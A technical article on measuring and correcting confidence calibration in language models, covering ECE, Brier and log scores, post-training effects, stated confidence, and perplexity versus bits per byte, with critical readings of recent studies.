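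By Brier score, the confidences of some post-trained models are no better than a constant. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy $a$ would produce a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. All six base models beat that score, but four of the six chat models (both sizes of Qwen3 and of Gemma 3) did not. For Gemma 3 4B, the Brier score and the ECE are both close to its error rate of 0.419, as they would be if the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 1. By the inequality between ECE and NLL, its ECE of 0.421 implies a calibration loss of at least 0.35 nats. The study doesn't report NLL, but the actual loss is probably much larger, because NLL penalizes confident errors heavily.

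The ECEs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are probably ordinary top-label ECEs, although they write that they scored the probabilities of all four options. Gemma 3 4B has 58.1% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.416, but at that accuracy a Brier score averaged over all four options can't exceed 0.36. The reported numbers do fit scoring only the top answer.

The test set also seems to have been small. Of the 18 accuracies in the paper, 15 equal a whole number of questions out of 285 (62.81%, for example, is 179 out of 285). MMLU's development split has exactly 285 questions, five per subject, so the study probably used that instead of the full test set of about 14,000. With 285 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.05. Five of the six base models have an ECE close to that, so their measured error may be mostly noise. The increases for Qwen3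 4B and Gemma 3 are far too large to be noise, but the increase for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, could be. The effect of the template is small for each model, though it has the same direction in all six.

### Are models overconfident in their own answers?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute part of the overconfidence to what they call ownership bias. To test for it, they showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of "true" as the next token. They did this for each of the four options. They put the proposed answer in the assistant's turn in one version of the prompt, as if the model had written it, and in the user's turn in the other.

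On average, confidence was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 9.8 points higher. The difference in ECE ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 25.2 for Gemma 3 4B, and was 7.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gaps were larger when the models stated their confidence in writing. The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This requires one more query but no training.

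The effect looks real, but it explains less than the paper's title suggests. Ownership bias can't directly account for the ECEs in the table, because the evaluator reads the letter probabilities before the model has given an answer of its own to be overconfident about. When the models judged proposed answers, adding the chat template lowered ECE for three of the six.

The test also favours any change that lowers confidence. Three out of four proposed answers are wrong, so the average confidence should be 25%, and the four confidences for a question should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, they summed on average to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. Lowering every confidence by a fixed amount would therefore also have improved ECE. A measure of discrimination such as AUROC would show whether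 models judge a user's answers better or are just more sceptical of them, but the paper doesn't report one. Its plots of confidence show no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimises NLL on the next token. Because NLL is a strictly proper score, a model that has fully minimised it assigns each possible next token its true probability.

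The model may still be miscalibrated on an exam for three reasons, which researchers can check separately. The first is that the network may be too small, or trained too briefly, to come close to the minimum of its training loss. Consistent with this, Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger models, and *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration improved with both model size and the length of pretraining.

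Exam questions are also a tiny part of the training text, so what a model learns about other text has to carry over to them. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. Varying the wording of questions did little to improve the calibration of the Llama 2 base model, which was already well calibrated on single phrasings. The paper concludes that large base models generalise well from the wording of a question to its meaning, and that post-training may undo some of this.

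The last reason is that log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, so a common misconception could make a base model confidently wrong. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish between the truth and what people write. They did find that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which is built around such misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed the options. But there is little reason to expect good calibration on questions where most written sources are wrong.

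### Why reward training need not

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that score highly with a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Picking A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 gives an expected reward of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, while always picking A gives 0.70. Expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, whereas expected NLL is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.7.

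In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is that model's probability for an answer, $r$ the expected reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best achievable probabilities are

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With a calibrated starting model and $\beta = 1/3$, the confidence in A rises from 0.70 to 0.89, but A is still correct 70% of the time. When there are two options and the confidence is not too far from 0.5, the formula has almost the same effect as multiplying the logits by $1 + 1/(2\beta)$, which is 2.5 here. Dividing the resulting logits by 2.5 brings the confidence back down from 0.89 to 0.69.

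Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that their RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.97, with the remaining 0.03 divided equally among three options, falls to 0.68. The value of $\beta$ above is chosen to match that temperature, so the agreement isn't independent evidence, but it does show how reward training could produce an error that a single temperature mostly removes. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways a temperature can't repair.

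In practice, reward models score responses by how much people like them, which is only loosely related to whether they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two related explanations. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave confident responses higher scores whether or not they were correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates probability on the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that may be right.

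Instruction tuning, which usually comes before reward training, can itself harm calibration, even though it minimises NLL as pretraining does. Unlike pretraining data, instruction data typically pair each instruction with one response, often written by another model, and training may repeat a fairly small dataset several times. A network can then lower its loss by becoming nearly certain of the responses it has seen. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* reports that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm.

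He and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested two models zero-shot on MMLU at each stage of training. The first, built on Llama 7B, became more confident during both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The second, Zephyr, was built on Mistral 7B. Its confidence didn't change during instruction tuning but rose sharply during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After instruction tuning, the Mistral model was still as well calibrated as its base version. Because both studies covered so few models, the safest reading is that either stage can cause overconfidence but neither necessarily does.

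### Restoring calibration

Fitting a temperature on labelled questions is the simplest remedy, but it can't help with answers whose recorded probability is exactly 1, because dividing the logits leaves them at 1. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini's confidence was 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's was 1.0 on 22.7%. A more flexible correction can still lower the confidence of all these answers to the group's actual accuracy. With the paper's own correction, average ECE on new test questions was below 5% on most benchmarks, though it was 7.4% on the medical exam MedMCQA.

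Other methods use the base model as a reference, much as the corrections for adapted CLIP models use the original CLIP. A method by He and colleagues uses a few examples per task to adjust the post-trained model towards the base model's calibrated probabilities. Users of commercial models can rarely do this, because they have no access to the base version.

It is also possible to change the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested two ways of making the reward depend on whether high confidence is justified. For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, one of them lowered the ECE of stated confidences from 0.173 to 0.046 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, at almost the same accuracy. (Ordinary reinforcement learning had itself lowered ECE slightly compared with instruction tuning alone, which is another reason not to blame it for all overconfidence.)

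Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, look for a correction that works on subjects and formats for which the user has no labels. Their method, CALM, fine-tunes a post-trained model by solving two linked problems:

1. Every token in the vocabulary gets its own scale and shift for its logit. Temperature scaling is the special case with one scale for all tokens and no shifts.
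2. The lower-level problem trains the model's weights to minimise NLL on example answers, with these scales and shifts built into the loss.
3. The upper-level problem adjusts the scales and shifts so that the model's predictions on held-out inputs have higher entropy. This step needs no labels.

Solving such a "bilevel" problem exactly would take far too much computation for a large network, so CALM approximates it with ordinary gradient steps. Maximising entropy alone would push every model towards a uniform guess, even one that wasn't overconfident, and the lower-level problem is meant to prevent this.

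In the main test, Jin and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, and tested them on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and the science exam ARC-Challenge. The "new domain" columns show those results. For the "same domain" columns, they trained and tested the models on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, CALM, new domain | ECE, unmodified | ECE, temperature, new domain | ECE, CALM, new domain | ECE, temperature, same domain | ECE, CALM, same domain |
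|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 66.8% | 64.5% | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 44.7% | 45.0% | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.7% | 59.0% | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 51.6% | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

On the new domain, CALM lowered ECE for all four models and had the lowest ECE of any method for three. A temperature fitted on a different domain lowered ECE for two models and raised it for the other two, leaving the average at 0.17. When fitted on labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions, ordinary temperature scaling beat CALM on every model, often by a wide margin, and it never changes which answer a model picks. It is probably the best first choice for anyone with a few hundred labelled questions from their own task.

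CALM succeeded on the new domain but reduced accuracy. Mistral lost 8.2 points on the test questions, and the Llama model lost 5.8 points on average across five other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the lowest ECE while keeping at least 80% of the original accuracy, which is a generous allowance. They report that the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs, so the exact margins for these two are uncertain.

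The borrowed temperature may have performed poorly because the response format changed. Jin and colleagues' description of the test suggests that they fitted it on Alpaca, in which case it had to transfer from free-form responses to single letters. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 only had to work across several sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperatures may transfer well between subjects and badly between formats, but this experiment can't separate the effect of a new subject from that of a new format.

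### Similar accuracy, different ECE: Finnish health records

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested post-trained models on a task much closer to real use. The models answered 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment, with the complete patient record in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right option for 95.7% of questions and had an ECE of 0.123, while Llama-3.3-70B chose it for 95.0% and had an ECE of 0.039. The difference in accuracy is about 12 questions, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss the difference in calibration.

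The study also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which implies an average confidence of about 0.83 for Llama-3.1 and about 0.99 for Llama-3.3. The model with the higher ECE was underconfident. All 11 models in this part of the study were post-trained, and five were underconfident on average, so overconfidence on MMLU doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks and scoring methods.

The scoring method may be part of the reason. Saukkoriipi and colleagues scored the full text of each option rather than its letter, and normalised the scores by length, which acts much like a higher temperature. They scored both Llama models this way, so the method could explain why Llama-3.1 was underconfident but not, by itself, why Llama-3.3 wasn't.

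Llama-3.3's ECE of 0.039 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 95% of the time and always reported a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 0.05. Llama-3.3's average confidence is about 0.99, so at most about 12% of its answers can have a confidence below 0.9. Staff who checked only those answers would have little to do, but whether they would catch most of the model's 83 errors depends on its discrimination (how well its confidences separate right answers from wrong ones), which the study doesn't report. Llama-3.1's underconfidence might be easy to correct with a temperature fitted on a few dozen labelled records. If Llama-3.1 also has better discrimination than Llama-3.3, it would be the better choice despite an ECE three times as high.

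## Confidence in free-form and reasoned answers

People mostly ask language models open questions, and the models reply in sentences, often after long reasoning. An evaluator then has no short list of options whose probabilities could serve as confidences. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, name three obstacles: many strings can express the same answer; post-training and the method of picking tokens distort token probabilities; and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct ones.

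Reasoning can also make token probabilities a poor measure of confidence. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the next-token probability of C will be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compute ECE from token probabilities as well as from stated confidence. They also got no usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models, and GPT-4o's interface returned only the five most likely tokens.

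An evaluator can still compute ECE for free-form and reasoned answers, but has to choose a rule for what counts as correct and a source of confidence scores.

### One question, three confidences

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia and it has only five possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.34 |
| "Canberra" | 0.28 |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.20 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.14 |
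| "Melbourne" | 0.04 |

The most likely single string is wrong, but the three strings that mean Canberra have a total probability of 0.62. Canberra is therefore the most likely meaning, with a confidence of 0.62.

Real models can produce too many strings to list, so evaluators usually sample. If we ask ten times and get Canberra in some form seven times, the agreement among samples gives a confidence of 0.7. This estimates the 0.62, with a standard error of 0.15 for ten samples and 0.07 for fifty. Evaluators can also add up the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled for each answer. If the long sentence and "Melbourne" never appeared, Canberra gets 0.48 and Sydney 0.34, or 0.59 and 0.41 after rescaling. When a model reasons first, too many reasoning texts can lead to the same answer to add up their probabilities, so agreement is the practical choice.

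The third source is stated confidence. The model might reply "Canberra" and add that it is 95% sure. It generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number need not match the 0.62.

The answer is right in all three cases, but it falls into a different ECE bin each time. Only results over many questions can show which source is best calibrated.

ECE also depends on the correctness rule, because the grader has to accept "It's Canberra." as well as "Canberra". For maths problems, a program can extract the final number. For most other questions, evaluators use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes affect the ECE. If it wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, a calibrated model's answers at confidence 0.90 will appear right only 85.5% of the time. Some tasks need a stricter check. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer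 science, models state a confidence while writing a proof, and the proof counts as correct if a verifier accepts it.

### When calibration over meanings emerges

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why the share of probability on "Canberra" in all its phrasings should match how often such answers are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose a mechanism that would produce this match:

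1. Suppose that on some questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down every string with that meaning until they total 60%, and scaling up the rest, would lower the NLL by $0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$ nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.
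2. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Earlier theory supports this in part, but nobody has proved it for language models.
3. The adjustment has to begin with the first token of the reply. It is therefore easy to learn only if the network can predict, from the question alone, how its replies will divide among the possible meanings. Here they prove a weaker result: given such predictions at each point in the reply, a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities.

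The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise NLL. It also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, because on a hard problem the network can't predict its answer until it has worked it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 replies per question, grouped them by meaning, and measured smooth ECE. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family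 built on Mistral 7B, direct preference optimisation harmed calibration while instruction tuning had little effect, which agrees with He and colleagues' results on MMLU.

Base models became underconfident on school maths problems when they reasoned step by step. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right number and the other 20 are spread across different wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6. But the evaluation scores the most common answer, which is nearly always right. A user who asks only once would get the right answer about 60% of the time, so 0.6 is a fair confidence for that user.

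In the most direct test of the mechanism, the team trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers, which requires no answer key. The more accurately the add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was. This is better evidence for the explanation than the calibration results alone, although it covers only one model family and one dataset. All the prompts in the study contained five worked examples, so none of these results is zero-shot.

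### Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

Drawing fifty samples per question takes a lot of computation, and the theory offers little assurance for most commercial models anyway, because they are post-trained. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes much less computation. Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models, five of which are sold as reasoning models: o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. Their evaluation is zero-shot in the sense used here, although they call it "one-shot prompting", because the example in each prompt is only an output template with placeholders such as "<Question>" and contains no solved question.

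The paper reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. An unweighted average of its results by model and question set gives 80% and 73%, so the gap depends somewhat on the weighting or scoring. The differences between question sets are much larger. The table averages the published results over the 11 models. ECE uses ten equal-width bins plus one for a confidence of exactly 1.

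| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science, multiple choice) | 96% | 91% | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | 0.15 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | 0.11 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | 0.30 |
| LifeEval (guessing age at death) | 53% | 61% | 0.10 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | 0.18 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

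LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues devised, isolates the effect by changing only the difficulty. A model is told, for example, that an American man has reached the age of 25. It guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability, so scoring doesn't depend on whether individual guesses are right. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, hardly changed with difficulty.

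The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. A language-model judge found strong signs of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE was 0.040, so memorised tables can't be the whole explanation.

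On the logic puzzles, the "reasoning" label did not reliably predict accuracy. Four models got at least 95% right, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model. The other seven, including both Claude Sonnets, got between 29% and 45% right while stating average confidences of 64% to 90%. High accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration, as o3 was right 97% of the time but had an average confidence of 82%. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the team kept only questions that every model had answered in a valid format.

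The HaluEval results need to be interpreted separately because "accuracy" there is just the share of supplied answers that are true, which is the same for every model. The prompt also presents the supplied answer as the model's own, which may have raised the models' confidence, given the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

Whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities depends on the test. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE, but this comparison disadvantaged the token probabilities, which were taken after written reasoning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had chat models judge proposed answers on MMLU, average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the probability of "true", though most of the proposed answers were wrong, so high confidence raised ECE.

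### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The most visible calibration figures for recent models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a very hard test whose final version has 2,500 expert-level questions. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. Each model states a confidence with its answer, and o3-mini compares the answer with the key.

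The published "calibration error" is the root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ordinary ECE, and the two are equal if every bin has the same gap. The usual code uses equal-mass bins, which hold 50 answers each in *AssertBench* (2025) and 40 in *TCSAlgBench*.

The models in the original paper had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and RMS errors between 73% and 89%. The next table shows figures from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late November 2026. Wikipedia's article on the exam gave the same results for the four named models in May. The last column is roughly the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

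| Entry | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second highest | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Lowest accuracy | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |

Newer results often leave out calibration. The same leaderboard lists Sonnet 5.5's accuracy, 46.1%, but not its calibration error. In October, Scale Labs' overview page listed only accuracies for HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of the exam, including 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon.

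The RMS error falls from 89% at the bottom of the table to 39% at the top, mostly because accuracy improves. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which falls from 97% to 45% in the last column. Nakkiran and colleagues draw this value as a ceiling in their plots, and found that for overconfident models accuracy predicted little about calibration error beyond that ceiling. The second entry is as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its RMS error is 20% instead of 51%, a difference that accuracy can't explain. Its average confidence can't have been above 67%.

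The exam's question selection also inflates measured overconfidence. Exact-answer questions went to review only if several leading models had failed them, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 questions with a confidence of 0.80 and gets 8,000 right. If only the 2,000 it got wrong are kept, the same answers have an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 80%. The effect is weaker for models that weren't used in the filtering, but they will share some of the same mistakes, as image classifiers do on ImageNet-A.

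This only partly excuses the scores, because many of the questions are visibly obscure, and a model whose confidence tracked difficulty well would state low numbers for them. But the model isn't told that other models failed these questions, so some overconfidence is unavoidable on a set filtered this way. An RMS error of 50% here is therefore a poor predictor of the error on everyday questions, where LifeEval and SciQ suggest that the same model might even be underconfident.

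Wrong answer keys also raise measured calibration error, especially for the most capable models. If 10% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would still have an RMS error of at least 10%. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a corrected version of the exam because the original contains ambiguous questions and incorrect answers.

### A log score for stated confidence

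A stated confidence covers only the answer given, which isn't enough for NLL, but an evaluator can always score it on whether that answer is right. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the binary log score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_i \ln c_i + (1-a_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right].$$

For the right answer "Canberra", this gives 0.05 nats with the stated confidence of 0.95, 0.36 with the agreement of 0.7, and 0.48 with the summed probability of 0.62. If the answer were wrong, the same confidences would give 3.00, 1.20 and 0.97. On a hard exam, wrong answers account for most of the average loss. A model that is right 46.4% of the time and always states 97% confidence has an average loss of 1.89 nats, compared with 0.69 if it always stated 46.4%.

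The log score on correctness is strictly proper for the stated confidence, but the model also chooses the answers. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using the exam's calibration error as a measure of hallucination for the same reason. Such a model has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% has an error of 100%. A log score on correctness should therefore be reported with the accuracy.

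The likelihood of the answer text is a different quantity. If the key says "Canberra", the model in the example has an NLL of $-\ln 0.28 = 1.27$ nats. If the key says "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", the NLL is 1.97, although the model and the fact are the same. The first number splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\ln 0.28 = -\ln 0.62 - \ln\frac{0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.48 + 0.80.$$

Uncertainty about the city contributes 0.48 to the NLL, and uncertainty about the wording contributes 0.80. A chat model that usually answers in full sentences will have a high NLL on one-word answer keys, even if its uncertainty about the facts is no greater than another model's.

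The two scores also differ when the leading answer is wrong. If the answer key listed "Melbourne", the binary log score would be 0.97, because it depends only on the 0.38 probability that the model assigned to all answers other than Canberra. The NLL would be 3.22, because the model assigned Melbourne only 0.04. If the key listed "Sydney", the binary score would still be 0.97, but the NLL would be 1.08.

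Researchers can also use the Brier score on correctness, which stays finite when a model states 100% and is wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did this for 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% right. The Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination, so it doesn't by itself support the paper's claim that Claude was the best calibrated. A human tester who got 70.5% right scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.208, so the tester's lower score came from knowing which answers were doubtful.

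## Held-out likelihood of text and of benchmark answers

Papers on language models use the name NLL, or simply "loss", for three different quantities.

- **Text NLL** is the average loss per token on ordinary writing that the model didn't see in training, such as a new encyclopedia article.
- **Answer-string NLL** is the loss on the exact wording of the correct answer after a question. The wording competes with every other string the model could write.
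- **Closed-list NLL** is the loss on the correct option after the evaluator has rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a question that separates the last two. A person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Suppose a model that sees only the question gives these strings the following probabilities:

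| Reply | Listed? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Bathtub" | no | 0.300 |
| "Puddle" | yes | 0.006 |
| "Whirlpool bath" | yes | 0.004 |
| "Cup" | yes | 0.001 |
| "Coffee cup" | yes | 0.001 |

The answer-string NLL is $-\ln 0.004 = 5.52$ nats. The four options have a total probability of 0.012, so the closed-list NLL is $-\ln(0.004/0.012) = 1.10$. If a different prompt made every option 50 times as likely, the answer-string NLL would fall to 1.61, the closed-list NLL would stay at 1.10, and the text NLL would also stay the same because it doesn't involve the question.

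### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers usually report text NLL in one of two converted forms. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

which *The Word and the Way* (2026) defines equivalently as the inverse probability of the text, normalised by its length. A perplexity of 11 means that the model's loss is the same as for a uniform guess among 11 tokens.

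Bits per byte divides the total loss by the size of the text in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. If the loss is $L$ nats per token and the average token covers $b$ bytes, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{\,b \,\times\, \text{bits per byte}}.$$

The difference matters because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, don't all split it in the same places. Suppose two models process the same 1,000-byte passage.

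| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with short tokens | 250 | 2.4 nats | 11.0 | 600 nats | 0.87 |
| Model with long tokens | 200 | 2.8 nats | 16.4 | 560 nats | 0.81 |

The second model has a much higher perplexity, yet it assigns the passage a higher probability. Its loss per token is higher only because each token covers more text, which makes it harder to predict. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that perplexity also depends on the domain, so values are comparable only within a fixed setup. Bits per byte removes the dependence on the tokenizer but not on the text. It is also hard to compare across languages, because the usual encoding, UTF-8, stores an English letter in one byte, a Cyrillic letter in two and most Chinese characters in three.

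### From GPT-2 to smooth trends

Before 2019, researchers mostly trained a language model on one dataset and measured its perplexity on held-out text from the same dataset. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested OpenAI's GPT-2 on datasets it had not been trained for. Its tokenizer could represent any string, so they could compute the log-probability of any dataset and divide it by the number of whatever units earlier papers had used. The largest model beat the previous best result on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. The table shows four of them.

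| Dataset | Measure | Previous best | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | Perplexity | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia) | Bits per byte | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

The failure on One Billion Word is probably weak evidence about GPT-2's grasp of English, because the dataset's sentences are shuffled, which removes the long-range context GPT-2 could have used. Removing preprocessing artifacts from the test sets, such as punctuation split off from words, improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, so zero-shot perplexity can partly reflect the text's formatting.

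Likelihood can improve when accuracy does not. From GPT-2's second-largest version to its largest, accuracy at filling in missing common nouns fell from 93.45% to 93.30%, but the loss improved on all seven datasets for which the GPT-2 paper reports it. A question counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.05 while a wrong answer stays at 0.06, the question is still marked wrong, but the answer-string NLL falls by 3.9 nats.

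Developers rely on this when they experiment with small models, which are often no better than chance on hard benchmarks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures bits per byte on the reference answers to maths, trivia and programming problems for this reason. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes for three models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Bits per byte on benchmark answers generally gave smoother curves than accuracy. When a curve had a clear minimum, the minimum was near the batch size with the lowest text NLL.

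### Does lower text loss mean better benchmark results?

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and tested them zero-shot on multiple-choice benchmarks. Answer-string NLL followed text NLL closely, along a curve of the form

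$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answers}}.$$

The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses a model could reach with a given set of pretraining data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted. The relationship held even on ARC-Challenge, for models whose accuracy never rose above chance.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, had little effect, and model size and optimiser settings hardly mattered. Two models that were trained on the same data and have the same text NLL should therefore have nearly the same loss on correct answers. This is much more useful to a developer who controls the data than to someone choosing between two companies' models, which were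 trained on different and usually undisclosed collections.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as text NLL fell. On the other tasks, accuracy was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse. The choice of held-out text could also reverse a comparison between training corpora. Among models with equal loss on C4, a collection of web pages, those trained on a corpus called RedPajama answered questions in a conversation better than those trained on C4. Among models with equal loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better. RedPajama includes code, so models trained on it probably predicted code better without answering the conversational questions any better.

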